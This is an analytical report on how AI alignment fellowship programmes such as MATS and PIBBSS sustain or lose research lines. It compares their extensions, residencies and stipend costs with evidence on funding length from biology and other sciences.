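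Between these papers, a research organisation called Simplex supported the line. Shai and Riechers had founded it by May 2024. Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025) describes Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute, which the Simplex researchers also gave as their affiliation in February 2026. Shai and Riechers now lead a stream at MATS, so a former MATS fellow is choosing projects for new fellows.

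### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe founded it, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda of applying it to alignment. The link to fellowships is Jesse Hoogland, who took part in MATS under Evan Hubinger and in 2023 became executive director of Timaeus, a new research organisation.

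Conferences helped bring people together before Timaeus existed. One respondent to the 2024 MATS alumni survey had organised two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, and thought that probably neither would have happened without the programme.

*Announcing Timaeus* (October 2023) reported a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. The main backers included Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, Hoogland's former programme. The grant was about seven times the median initial grant that Arb found for AI Safety Camp's follow-on projects. By February 2025, Timaeus had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year.

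The central quantity in this research is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains a model's parameters. A low value means that many parameters can change without making the model much worse. If two solutions fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian learning prefers the one with the lower coefficient by odds of roughly

n^Δλ to 1,

where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1.

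When Timaeus launched, it bet that important structures in neural networks form in distinct stages, but admitted that nobody knew how common such stages were. Four months later, it no longer expected all structure to form this way, but thought enough did for the approach to be viable. In 2024, it developed versions of the coefficient for individual parts of a model and applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. It then began to measure "susceptibilities", or how parts of a model respond to small changes in the training data.

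In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed this measurement by starting with the internal change they wanted and calculating which changes to the data should produce it. In one experiment, small transformers had to classify strings of brackets. They could classify the training data perfectly either by checking whether the brackets nested properly or by counting whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Changing the data shifted the share of models that learned each rule. These tests are simple, and the method has not yet made a leading AI system safer.

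George Wang was already a research assistant at Timaeus in February 2024, so he had been able to spend about two years on connected studies, which a series of fellowships does not guarantee. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an established mathematician and assistant professor at the University of Toronto, joined this line of research through the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship and worked on extending one of the theory's main formulas. Researchers have since applied the tools beyond language models, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026).

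### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The method reached alignment fellows through the start-up Conjecture, where Lee Sharkey and two colleagues built an artificial dataset from known features in 2022 and showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover them.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Logan Riggs and a co-author wrote their own to replicate the company's first results, and published it with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They planned to continue in the weeks before MATS began. About two weeks later, they reported in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that they had also reproduced the company's core results on small language models.

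Riggs and Sharkey both co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made the method widely known among alignment researchers. According to the acknowledgements, MATS had "greatly helped" Hoagy Cunningham, while Riggs had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. MATS can fairly take some credit for the paper, but not for the idea behind it.

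Cunningham's work as a fellow lasted because a large company, Anthropic, wanted the same research done. Anthropic then gave the method far more computing power than a fellow could afford. One of its researchers, Trenton Bricken, had also replicated Conjecture's early result, and the company later applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Cunningham co-wrote the paper on that work, *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

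Fellows continued to join this line of research. At PIBBSS in 2024, Matthew Clarke, who had previously worked in biomedical research, found that the features sparse autoencoders identify often occur together, although researchers had tended to treat them as independent. Sharkey and Neel Nanda co-wrote a critical 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, which also belongs to the line because showing where a method fails can advance the research.

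Others kept working on sparse autoencoders after such criticism. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites earlier work in which even simple baselines outperformed the method, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) appeared as late as October. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects the method to computational mechanics by searching for the geometric patterns that Shai and Riechers predicted. It is hard to confirm that such a pattern represents beliefs, though, because nobody knows the true hidden states in ordinary text.

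### How one fellow's work reaches the next

For a later fellow to take over a project, several things have to go right.

| Step | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The first fellow leaves usable code and notes | The code is private, or the notes omit failed attempts |
| Someone notices that a new project follows from the old one | The mentor has left, or a different research manager is in charge |
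| That person introduces the two fellows | The first fellow has moved on and nobody gets in touch |
| The new fellow reproduces the old result | The code no longer runs, or the result was wrong |
| The new fellow has time to go further | Catching up takes most of the programme |

The MATS fellows who unknowingly extended an earlier fellow's work were not introduced to that fellow in time. If they lost three weeks as a result, that was 30% of a ten-week programme.

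Mentors could make the connection, but MATS reports that they were less involved during extensions, and former fellows advise newcomers to plan for their mentor's absence. This is also when many fellows are finishing their results and have the most to pass on. About 45% of the fellows on the spring 2024 extension worked remotely, so chance meetings in an office were less likely to help.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 46% wanted more introductions to collaborators.

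If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the same mentor supervises both fellows, nobody else has to notice the connection or make the introduction, which leaves three steps and raises the chance to 0.8³, or about 51%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a mentor who stays with a question can matter. Piotrowski worked directly with two people who wrote the paper he was extending, so he didn't have to find out who they were.

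Public writing can serve some of the same purpose. Riggs and his co-author had no access to Conjecture's code, but they had a clear post to follow and Sharkey answered their questions. They then published their own code, so the next person didn't have to reconstruct the method from the post. Whoever succeeds Ines would need her working code and the exact models she used, as well as the explanations she had ruled out.

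### Why do some lines stop?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a research line ran out of time or failed, because the papers stop in both cases. The last results can help. We would expect a line that ran out of time to end with an unresolved or promising result, like Ines's. If the evidence ended the work, someone should be able to name a prediction that failed and should have been free to continue.

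Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders in 2025 fits the second description. The researchers were employees with no fellowship deadline, and they could cite their failed prediction about probes on unfamiliar data as a reason, so a shortage of time is a poor explanation for their decision.

However, the team was still choosing between uses of its time. A team with fewer promising alternatives might have kept trying to improve the method after the same result. Other researchers did keep trying, so the decision ended much of one team's work but not the wider line of research. It also shows that a research group with secure funding can drop a line for good reasons, so an abandoned fellowship project is not necessarily a loss.

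Ammann describes a different problem in theoretical work. She has seen many ideas that seemed compelling but led to nothing tangible, because no feedback loop forced the researchers to make them testable. Thomas Kwa had a similar complaint about a project at MIRI. These researchers hadn't necessarily run out of time or seen a prediction fail. An extra year would have helped only if they had used it to find a test.

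As a remedy, Ammann would like PIBBSS to take early ideas from the first few levels of an informal readiness scale to the middle levels, where they have some initial results and other researchers can engage with them and judge their merits. This is a more realistic goal for a short programme than completing a research line, provided someone else is ready to fund the next stage.

Funding can disappear for reasons unrelated to an individual project. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explains his personal grant of $25,000 and notes that the usual large funders had been moving away from interpretability and agent foundations. One respondent to the 2024 MATS alumni survey had applied for AI safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful. Longer funding might have kept this person in research, but they didn't mention leaving a research question unfinished.

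None of these accounts shows a promising project ending only because its three months were up. Such cases very likely exist, but to document one publicly, a former fellow would have to argue that a project she left years ago might have worked, and she would gain little by doing so.

### What the survivors can't show

Successful research lines are easier to find because they leave behind papers, organisations and interviews, and because programmes promote their best results. In its 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS highlights the work of six of its twelve fellows. It also lists all twelve in an appendix, which is unusually helpful because it lets readers trace every project.

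Even a complete search of that cohort would give only a rough answer. If three of the twelve projects had continued, the observed rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57%. Case histories like the ones above can't establish a rate, because three surviving lines could have come from 30 projects or from 600.

These examples aren't independent either. Gietelink Oldenziel encouraged Shai and Riechers to apply computational mechanics to AI and was also on the founding team of Timaeus. Shai replicated Conjecture's early result on sparse autoencoders before his work on belief states. A few well-connected people may therefore account for much of what looks like a general pattern.

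The same research line can also count as a success for several programmes. MATS lists the first belief-state paper, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues, as fellow research under Riechers's name. PIBBSS can claim it because it supported Shai, and Lightspeed Grants funded the work before either programme was involved. All three contributed, but adding up their successes would count one research line three times.

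Counting citations can also make a research line look larger than it is. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which is about controlling models through their internal activity, cites both the 2024 and 2026 belief-state papers. Those papers have evidently influenced research on steering, but a citation alone doesn't make that research part of the same line.

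All three surviving lines had an idea that predated the fellowship, an experienced researcher who stayed with it, and an organisation that paid for later work. These advantages could explain their survival, but abandoned projects may have had some of them too. For example, if 9 out of 10 surviving projects and 81 out of 90 abandoned ones had an experienced mentor, the rate would be 90% in both groups, and having such a mentor would not help predict which projects last.

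## What do other sciences show about longer funding and training?

Testing whether more time would have saved some of the abandoned projects requires comparing similar researchers who had different amounts of time. No fellowship programme has published such a comparison, but economists have made one in biology, where some scientists have funding for much longer than others.

### Long grants in the life sciences

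In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He would have lost his funding without strong results by the end of the grant, but he got them within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

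*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether scientists take more risks when they are penalized less for failure. It compares NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit that funds biologists at their own universities. The two kinds of funding differ in several ways besides length.

| | NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
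| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical length | 3 years | 5 years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stops | Two more years of reduced funding |
| Feedback | Some | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| What the money supports | A specific project | Whatever the scientist chooses to study |

Howard Hughes picks people who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would mostly measure talent. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 scientists who joined between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated the chance p that Howard Hughes would choose each scientist, using facts such as earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

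p / (1 − p).

A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets about 0.11, so the stronger candidate counts nine times as much. Azoulay and colleagues left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group. For their preferred estimate, they also compared the change in each group's output, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

By that estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 97% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. These scientists also wrote about a third more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. It is hard to explain why better scientists would flop more often unless they were also taking more risks.

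These results don't show how much of the effect came from the extra years. Each Howard Hughes scientist got all the terms in the table at once, along with a generous budget, and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. First appointments ranged from three years for assistant professors to seven for full professors, but because length depended entirely on rank, the effects of the two can't be separated. The weighting also adjusts only for what Azoulay and colleagues could observe. If the selection juries were good at spotting people who were about to try something new, their choices explain some of the effect.

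Judging by the keywords on their papers, the Howard Hughes scientists changed topics more than the prize winners did, so the results don't show that long funding keeps people on one question. Longer and freer funding seems to have helped them start and finish risky projects, which sometimes meant leaving an existing research line.

Alignment fellows are in a different position from Howard Hughes scientists, who typically ran laboratories of 10 to 25 people and had already published important work, so their funder had good reason to overlook a few bad years. A funder knows much less about someone who has just finished a first project. The "short" grants also lasted three years, 13 times as long as a twelve-week fellowship, so we can't infer from the study what a fellow would gain from a year instead of three months.

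The gains also came late. The two groups published at similar rates for three years after the appointments, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. That would be too late for someone who expects transformative AI in three years. Alignment researchers might see results sooner, since Ines can test a probe in an afternoon, while Capecchi needed years to show that his method worked. But slow experiments may not explain the whole delay. Azoulay and colleagues spoke to eight current and former Howard Hughes scientists, and some recalled waiting until their first renewal before branching out. Fellows might be just as cautious, even if their experiments are fast.

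Alignment fellowships may find the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's lenient first review easier to copy than its budget. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and a scientist's recent papers predicted the outcome only at the second. MATS decides on extensions within a few months, based partly on the midway research plan.

### What would professors do with a longer grant?

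In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used imaginary grants to separate length from other terms. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 US institutions to suppose they had just received a grant with a randomly assigned size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow. The five options were riskier projects, faster work, projects further from their current research, larger ongoing projects, and greater accuracy.

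Each doubling of grant length reduced the share of professors who chose faster work by about 3.9 percentage points, from an average of 36%. Lengthening a grant from two years to ten would reduce the share by about nine points.

Grant length had no clear effect on risk-taking across the whole sample. The effect of doubling a grant's length was about seven points larger for professors with tenure than for those without, and Myers and Tham conclude that longer grants encourage risk only among tenured professors. They suggest that professors without tenure may face evaluations so soon that a longer grant makes little difference.

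Enlarging ongoing projects was the option closest to sustaining a research line. Professors chose it more often when the grant was bigger, but the grant's length had no clear effect. Myers and Tham calculate that realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length would shift professors' choices by only one or two points.

The Howard Hughes results might lead us to expect larger effects, but those scientists received several unusual terms together. People may also behave differently with a real grant than they say they would in a survey, where claiming to accept risk had no consequences for the professors. Only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although a correction based on randomly assigned reminders and rewards showed little sign that the low response rate had distorted the answers about money and time.

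The result for professors without tenure is discouraging for fellows, who have even less job security. A longer fellowship that still ends in a job search might make a fellow less hurried but no bolder. However, the shortest grant in the experiment lasted two years, which is long enough for several linked studies. Extending a fellowship from three months to a year could matter more, because it would make some projects possible that weren't before.

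Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. They modelled the value of a grant of A dollars over D years as proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where a higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. Their estimate of γ was 0.77. At that value, a professor with about $780,000 for three and a half years would give up only about $57,000, or 7%, for another year.

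If fellows had the same preferences as professors, they would accept 19% less money in total in exchange for twice as much time. A MATS fellow on $1,600 a week for 12 weeks receives $19,200. She would be equally happy with about $15,600 over 24 weeks, or $650 a week, which few people could live on in London or Berkeley. Professors can spread a grant over a longer period because most of their salary usually comes from elsewhere. A fellow lives on her stipend, so extra time is of little use to her without extra money.

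### Do longer placements keep students in science?

Undergraduates are closer to fellows in seniority. *Undergraduate research experiences broaden diversity in the scientific workforce* (Hernandez, Woodcock and colleagues, 2018) compared students who had done research under a faculty mentor with similar students who had not. Those who spent at least ten hours a week on research for two or more semesters or summers were more likely to earn a science degree, get into a graduate science programme, and be working or training in science six years after graduation. Having some research experience was not enough to make these outcomes more likely.

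An early presentation of the results on the National Academies website gives an odds ratio of 4.23 for getting into graduate school. If 20% of students without research experience got in, that ratio would imply that about 51% of those with long and intensive experience did. But the students chose how much research to do, and those who kept at it for a year may have been more interested in science from the start in ways that matching could not capture.

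If a semester lasts 15 weeks, the threshold is 300 hours. A MATS fellow passes it in eight weeks, while a SPAR mentee working the maximum of 20 hours a week for three months falls short at 260. But the threshold combines hours with months. If students stay in science because they have spent a year among scientists, a full-time fellow won't get the same benefit from 300 hours in eight weeks.

A more direct comparison comes from California State University, Long Beach, which ran two-year and one-year versions of the same research training programme. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact…* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) follows 53 students in the two-year version and 64 in the one-year version. Both groups did paid research with a mentor and had similar support.

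Of the students with publication records, 26% in the two-year programme published their research, compared with 10% in the one-year programme. Much of this gap could be because the two-year students had twice as long to publish. If their probability of publishing were the same each year, 26% over two years would mean about 14% a year. Only 18 students published, so the difference between 14% and 10% could easily be due to chance.

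The two-year students also rated their research skills slightly higher. But they were no more likely to go on to a doctorate (26% did, compared with 36% of the one-year students, which was not a statistically significant difference). In fellowship terms, the extra year seems to have helped project completion but not field retention. However, students were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and the programme had chosen the one-year students partly because they already had some research experience.

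Vu and colleagues also describe earlier research on a two-year programme in which students' ratings of their own data-analysis skills rose after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year and then rose again. The students may have overestimated themselves at first. A fellow who rates her progress in week twelve could be making the same mistake, so programmes should ask again a year later.

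Even a very short programme can report good retention. The University of Waterloo in Canada runs a summer school called USEQIP, short for Undergraduate School on Experimental Quantum Information Processing, which lasts only two weeks. Most students stay for a paid research internship over the rest of the summer. Donohue, Laforest and colleagues (2026) review the school's first 17 years in *USEQIP*.

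In early 2026, the organisers surveyed all 198 alumni from 2018 to 2025, and 36 replied. Of the 33 who had finished their undergraduate degrees, 18 (55%) were still in quantum information science. Even if those who replied were typical, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 70%.

The organisers also looked up alumni from every year online and found information on more than 80% of them. Of those who were no longer undergraduates, 66% had continued in quantum-related work or study. This search avoids the survey's response bias, though people who stay in a field may also be easier to find.

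The retention rate depends heavily on what counts as the field. Another nine of the 33 survey respondents worked in areas they considered close to quantum science. Including them raises the rate from 55% to 82%, about the same as the rates alignment programmes report after much longer fellowships.

USEQIP has recently admitted about 11% of applicants, partly for their enthusiasm for quantum research, and many of those admitted would probably have stayed in the field without the school. Donohue and colleagues have no comparison group, so they can't estimate how many. In the survey, 25 of the 36 respondents felt the school had influenced their careers a great deal, but people can feel this even if they would have taken the same path anyway. An alignment fellowship that also selects committed people could have high retention whether it lasted two weeks or two years, so its retention rate is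 weak evidence of whether its projects are long enough.

None of these studies followed individual research questions. A student who moves from quantum cryptography to superconducting circuits counts as a success for USEQIP, much as Ines counts as one for her programme.

### Exploring first, then focusing

Research on whole careers bears more directly on how long people stay with a topic. Many scientists have a "hot streak", a period in which they produce several of their most influential papers close together. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) examined what 20,040 scientists were working on before and during their hot streaks. They also studied artists and film directors.

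They sorted each scientist's papers into topics by checking which papers cited the same earlier work. They then measured how widely the scientist's attention was spread in a given period, using

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n,

where n is the number of papers and each p is the share of them on one topic. H is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. Six papers split three, two and one between three topics give an H of 0.56, while five on one topic and one on another give 0.25.

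The career of the chemist John Fenn shows almost exactly this change. Before his hot streak, Fenn worked on many subjects and had an H of 0.55. During it, his H fell to 0.25 as he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of turning large molecules into charged particles so that their mass can be measured. This work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole group. When scientists moved from a period of unusually varied work to one of unusually focused work, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than at a random point in their careers. A hot streak was less likely than usual to begin if the varied work didn't lead to focused work, or if the focused work didn't follow a varied period. The same was true of artists and directors.

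The increase is modest. If a hot streak had a 10% chance of starting at a random point, the shift would raise that chance to about 12%. Scientists may also focus because they are succeeding. A scientist whose paper attracts a lot of attention has good reason to write more on the same topic, and invitations and funding will encourage this. Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations and found none that consistently accounted for the pattern, but they could not randomly assign scientists to explore or focus.

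With those reservations, the study supports part of each side's case. Newcomers who try several topics are doing what many scientists did before their best work. But the researcher who does eight separate projects in the 24-month example only explores, and in this study exploration without later focus was a bad sign.

The study's timescale is also much longer than a fellowship's. The researchers used two-year windows to look for periods of varied and focused work, and measured a paper's influence by its citations over ten years. A fellow might explore faster, particularly with AI agents to run experiments, but nobody has tested whether a few months of exploration would have the same benefit. The study covers only published papers, so it leaves out ideas that scientists dropped after a few weeks, which make up much of a fellow's exploration. And a heavily cited alignment paper has not necessarily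 made AI safer.

Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a hot streak and larger ones during it. Simplex and Timaeus, the organisations behind two of the surviving alignment research lines, began with small teams too. A fellow can explore with one mentor and a laptop, but she may need money to hire colleagues once she finds something worth years of work.

In the preprint of their study, Liu and colleagues also found that the topic scientists chose to focus on tended to be neither their most recent nor their most cited. This matters for fellowship extensions, which usually continue a fellow's latest project. Someone who has completed two fellowships may decide that the first question was better, and she would then need a funder willing to let her return to it.

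## How can projects be given more time, and at what cost?

Most fellows who get more time get it by extending their current programme. In spring 2024, 36 of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter cohort stayed for a four-month extension, up from 26 in the previous round. MATS required them to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. In early 2025, MATS still decided extensions largely on the basis of outside funding and mentors' endorsements, so a funder's refusal could end a project that the mentor wanted to continue.

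Fellows no longer need their own grant, because MATS now arranges funding for the whole 6 to 12 months. The stipend is $7,680 a month, compared with the $6,400 MATS will pay during the main phase in winter 2027. Mentors still have to endorse the project, which is a problem for a fellow whose mentor has lost interest in her question.

In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of all fellows continue. Its autumn 2026 notice put the share at over 80%, but its winter 2027 notice gives that figure as the success rate among fellows who apply to continue. Some fellows don't apply, so 75% is probably more accurate for fellows as a whole.

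Multiplying the share who continue by the length of the extension gives the average extension per entrant, counting zero months for those who leave.

| Cohort | Extension | Share who continued | Average per entrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 4 months | 57% (36 of 63) | 2.3 months |
| Summer 2025 | 6 months | 77% (75 of 98) | 4.6 months |
| 2026, at 75% | 6–12 months | 75% | 4.5–9.0 months |
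| 2026, at 80% | 6–12 months | 80% | 4.8–9.6 months |

The summer 2025 count comes from MATS's call for its next cohort. In early 2024, the average entrant had about four and a half months, including the ten-week main phase. In 2026, the average is about seven to twelve months.

About a quarter of MATS fellows leave after three months and the rest have roughly 9 to 15 months, so fellows typically have more than three months for a project. But they still have only three months to convince a mentor and the reviewers that the project deserves more time, and they choose their question before they know whether they will get it. A cautious fellow will therefore pick something that would look finished in week twelve, even if she ends up with a year.

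Pivotal has moved in the same direction, with extensions of up to six months after its nine-week programme. In late 2025, Harvard FAS Career Services wrote that 70% of extension applicants had received funding, whereas Pivotal wrote that about 70% of fellows continued. By April 2026, Pivotal was accepting about 90% of extension applicants. At that rate, the main phase filters out few projects, and the programme works much like an eight-month fellowship with a check after nine weeks.

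### The MATS Residency

In August 2026, MATS launched a residency for people with a substantial body of work. It will take up to 30 residents a year and pay each $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on experience and the cost of living. Residents choose their own research agenda and work from London, Berkeley or Washington for at least a third of the time. They apply to one of three tracks, described in MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*.

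| Track | Who it is for | Length | Main feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | Experienced people moving into AI safety or changing their focus within it | 6–24 months | Help with finding the next post |
| Anchor | AI safety researchers who want to pursue a long-term agenda independently | 12–24 months | A review at 12 months to guide the second year |
| Incubation | Founders of new research agendas or organisations | 6–24 months | A funding workshop after the first block of work |

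The residency does little for someone like Ines, who has one short paper. MATS does not intend Bridge for people new to research. Anchor applicants don't need publications, but they need evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem on their own. Incubation is closed to people who want to join or extend an existing agenda, so a fellow who hoped to take over her mentor's research line could not use it.

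Experienced researchers have more to gain from a residency. It would have given Riechers, an established physicist, the same kind of machine-learning colleagues as MATS did, without putting him through a fellowship for newcomers.

Nobody has started a residency yet. MATS planned to interview shortlisted candidates in the first week of December 2026 and make final offers later that month, with the first residents starting in early 2027. A resident who stays two years will finish in 2029, and it will take longer to see whether anyone continues the work.

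### Do reviews bring the short cycle back?

Residents face a review after each block of work, which typically lasts 12 weeks, as long as a MATS fellowship. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, the resident submits a summary of the work, the evidence it produced and the objectives for the next block. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisors then assesses it for "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress".

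How much this matters depends on what happens after a bad review. MATS calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight", but it also lists recommendations on continued support among their tasks. It says residents should be able to take risks, and that it doesn't want an arbitrary writing schedule to interrupt Anchor residents. These aims are compatible if the panel mostly gives advice, but harder to reconcile if residents think they could lose their salary in week thirteen.

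A two-year residency has room for eight such reviews. If each had a 5% chance of ending the residency, only 66% of residents would reach the end (0.95⁸). At 10%, only 43% would. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended 15.5% of appointments at its first review, which came after several years. To keep its two-year total at or below that rate, MATS could end only about 2% of residencies at each review.

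Preparing for reviews also takes time. Ines spent 40 hours on her research plan and poster. A resident who spends that long on each of eight submissions will use eight working weeks out of two years.

Even so, a resident who passes her reviews is better off than someone doing eight fellowships. She has to show results every quarter, but she doesn't have to change her question, mentor or funder. In the break-even model of short and long projects, regular results didn't harm a research line as long as each study built on the last. The reviews could still push residents towards questions that produce visible evidence every 12 weeks, a pressure Wentworth thinks has shaped the field. MATS could reduce this pressure by promising not to end any residency in its first year for lack of results, while still giving feedback every quarter.

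### Affiliates, doctorates and stipends

PIBBSS had already tried a longer format with its affiliate programme, which at launch offered $5,000 a month for six months, with a review for a possible extension to 12. PIBBSS hoped some affiliates would get permanent positions. Affiliates had to submit a report every quarter, mainly to help them step back and plan.

In a later appeal for donations, PIBBSS highlighted five pieces of research. Two came from affiliates: the work on belief states by Shai and his co-authors, and a study of lying in language models that its authors began and finished as affiliates. The other three started in three-month fellowships and came out one or two years later, so some fellowship projects continued without an affiliate post. Because PIBBSS chose these examples, they don't show how often either route worked.

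PrincInt is not actively enrolling anyone in its affiliate programme, for which *Affiliate Program* lists pay of $6,000 to $10,000 a month. For 2026, it instead advertised its three-month fellowship and two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, with salaries of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. The postdocs offer more time than the affiliate programme did, but only for research on the mathematics of AI safety.

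A doctorate usually lasts three to six years. The student needs a university place and a willing supervisor, and then mostly answers to that supervisor and the department. Other academics judge supervisors partly by their students' success, which gives supervisors good reason to help their students but also a reason to steer them towards papers that conferences will accept.

One forum critic doubted that academic funding could support exploratory alignment research at all. The critic knew something about roughly a dozen professors on a public list of academics interested in AI existential safety, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily supervise such work. This was a personal impression, but a long contract doesn't remove the risk, because a student with four years can still spend them on a series of quick, publishable questions.

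In the same discussion, someone asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute didn't give talented young researchers a basic stipend and mentorship for one to three years. A grantmaker replied that even with much more money, it wasn't clear that "no questions asked" stipends were the right choice if recipients lacked mentors, useful feedback and access to leading AI models. The reply is reasonable, but the proposal had included mentorship, and the harder problem is finding someone willing to provide it for three years.

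| Route | Who decides whether it continues | Evidence on outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS extension | Mentor and blind reviewers | A small study of the 2024 extension, plus publication counts |
| Pivotal extension | Pivotal | Acceptance rates |
| MATS Residency | Staff and advisors | None until after the first intake in 2027 |
| PIBBSS affiliate programme | PIBBSS, after six months | Selected papers and careers |
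| Doctorate | Supervisor and department | Individual cases among MATS alumni |

Only the 2024 MATS extension has a follow-up study of its own, and MATS has since changed the terms.

### What a year of research costs

A MATS fellow receives $19,200 for 12 weeks. One resident's annual salary, $155,000 to $285,000, would fund about 8 to 15 of these stipends. An extension costs more than one stipend but less than a resident's annual salary.

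| What a funder could pay for instead | Stipend | For $155,000 | For $285,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12-week fellowship | $19,200 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| 6-month extension | $46,080 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 12-month extension | $92,160 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Fellowship and 12-month extension | $111,360 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Eight to 15 fellows work a combined 97 to 178 weeks. If each spends a quarter of their time choosing a question and learning the tools, as Ines did, 73 to 134 weeks are left for research. A resident who needs three weeks of preparation has 49 weeks left. Avoiding repeated preparation is therefore not enough to justify the cost of a resident. She has to be more productive per week, or produce something that a dozen separate short projects could not.

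Both may well be true of an experienced researcher with a good agenda. But the comparison also shows that the high cost comes from hiring senior people, not from giving them more time. A three-year stipend for a newcomer at the extension rate would total $276,480, slightly less than the best-paid resident earns in one year.

These figures compare only pay. Fellows also get housing, travel, meals and office space during the main phase. Residents get insurance, retirement contributions and up to $25,000 for relocation. Both programmes need staff to run them and experienced people to select and advise participants.

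Spending on computing power could change the ratio more than any of these. MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in winter 2027, or about $44,300 over 12 weeks, which is more than twice the stipend. Residents have no preset computing limit. If everyone used $16,000 a month, funding one resident for a year would cost as much as 5.5 to 7.5 fellowships instead of 8 to 15. Many projects need much less, and theorists may need almost none.

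PIBBSS's estimates include more of the cost of each place. It told donors that one more three-month fellow would cost about $30,000 and a six-month affiliate about $50,000, or roughly $10,000 and $8,300 a month. The longer placement was cheaper per month, but in January 2025 PIBBSS planned to use small, unrestricted donations to add fellows before affiliates.

Programmes could also give existing fellows more certainty. MATS, for example, could guarantee every fellow a six-month extension on admission, so that they could choose a nine-month question in the first week. Because 75% of fellows now continue, the guarantee would raise the average extension from 4.5 months per entrant to at most 6. At $7,680 a month, that would add at most $11,520 in stipends per entrant, or about $1.1 million for a cohort of 98. Some fellows would still leave early for a job, which would reduce the cost, but MATS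 would have to keep paying for projects that its reviewers would otherwise have rejected.

### Could long funding protect weak ideas?

A researcher with two years of guaranteed funding can spend all of it on an idea that was never going to work. She may be slow to notice that the idea is failing, and her funder may not want to admit a mistake.

In *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, MATS asks Incubation applicants to state what they will test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. Writing this down in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. Bridge and Anchor applicants submit a research plan but don't have to set such conditions, although they could be just as attached to their ideas.

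Stopping conditions work best when a researcher can drop an idea without losing her salary. If ending the project also ends the residency, she has a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. The Howard Hughes appointments avoided this problem by funding scientists and letting them change topics. A resident who abandons a failed method in month four and spends the next 20 months on a better one has used the time well.

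A funder can also start with short projects and extend only the promising ones. At MATS's rates, stipends for ten 12-week fellowships and two 12-month extensions would cost $376,320. The same money would cover both a fellowship and a 12-month extension for 3.4 people, with no selection in between.

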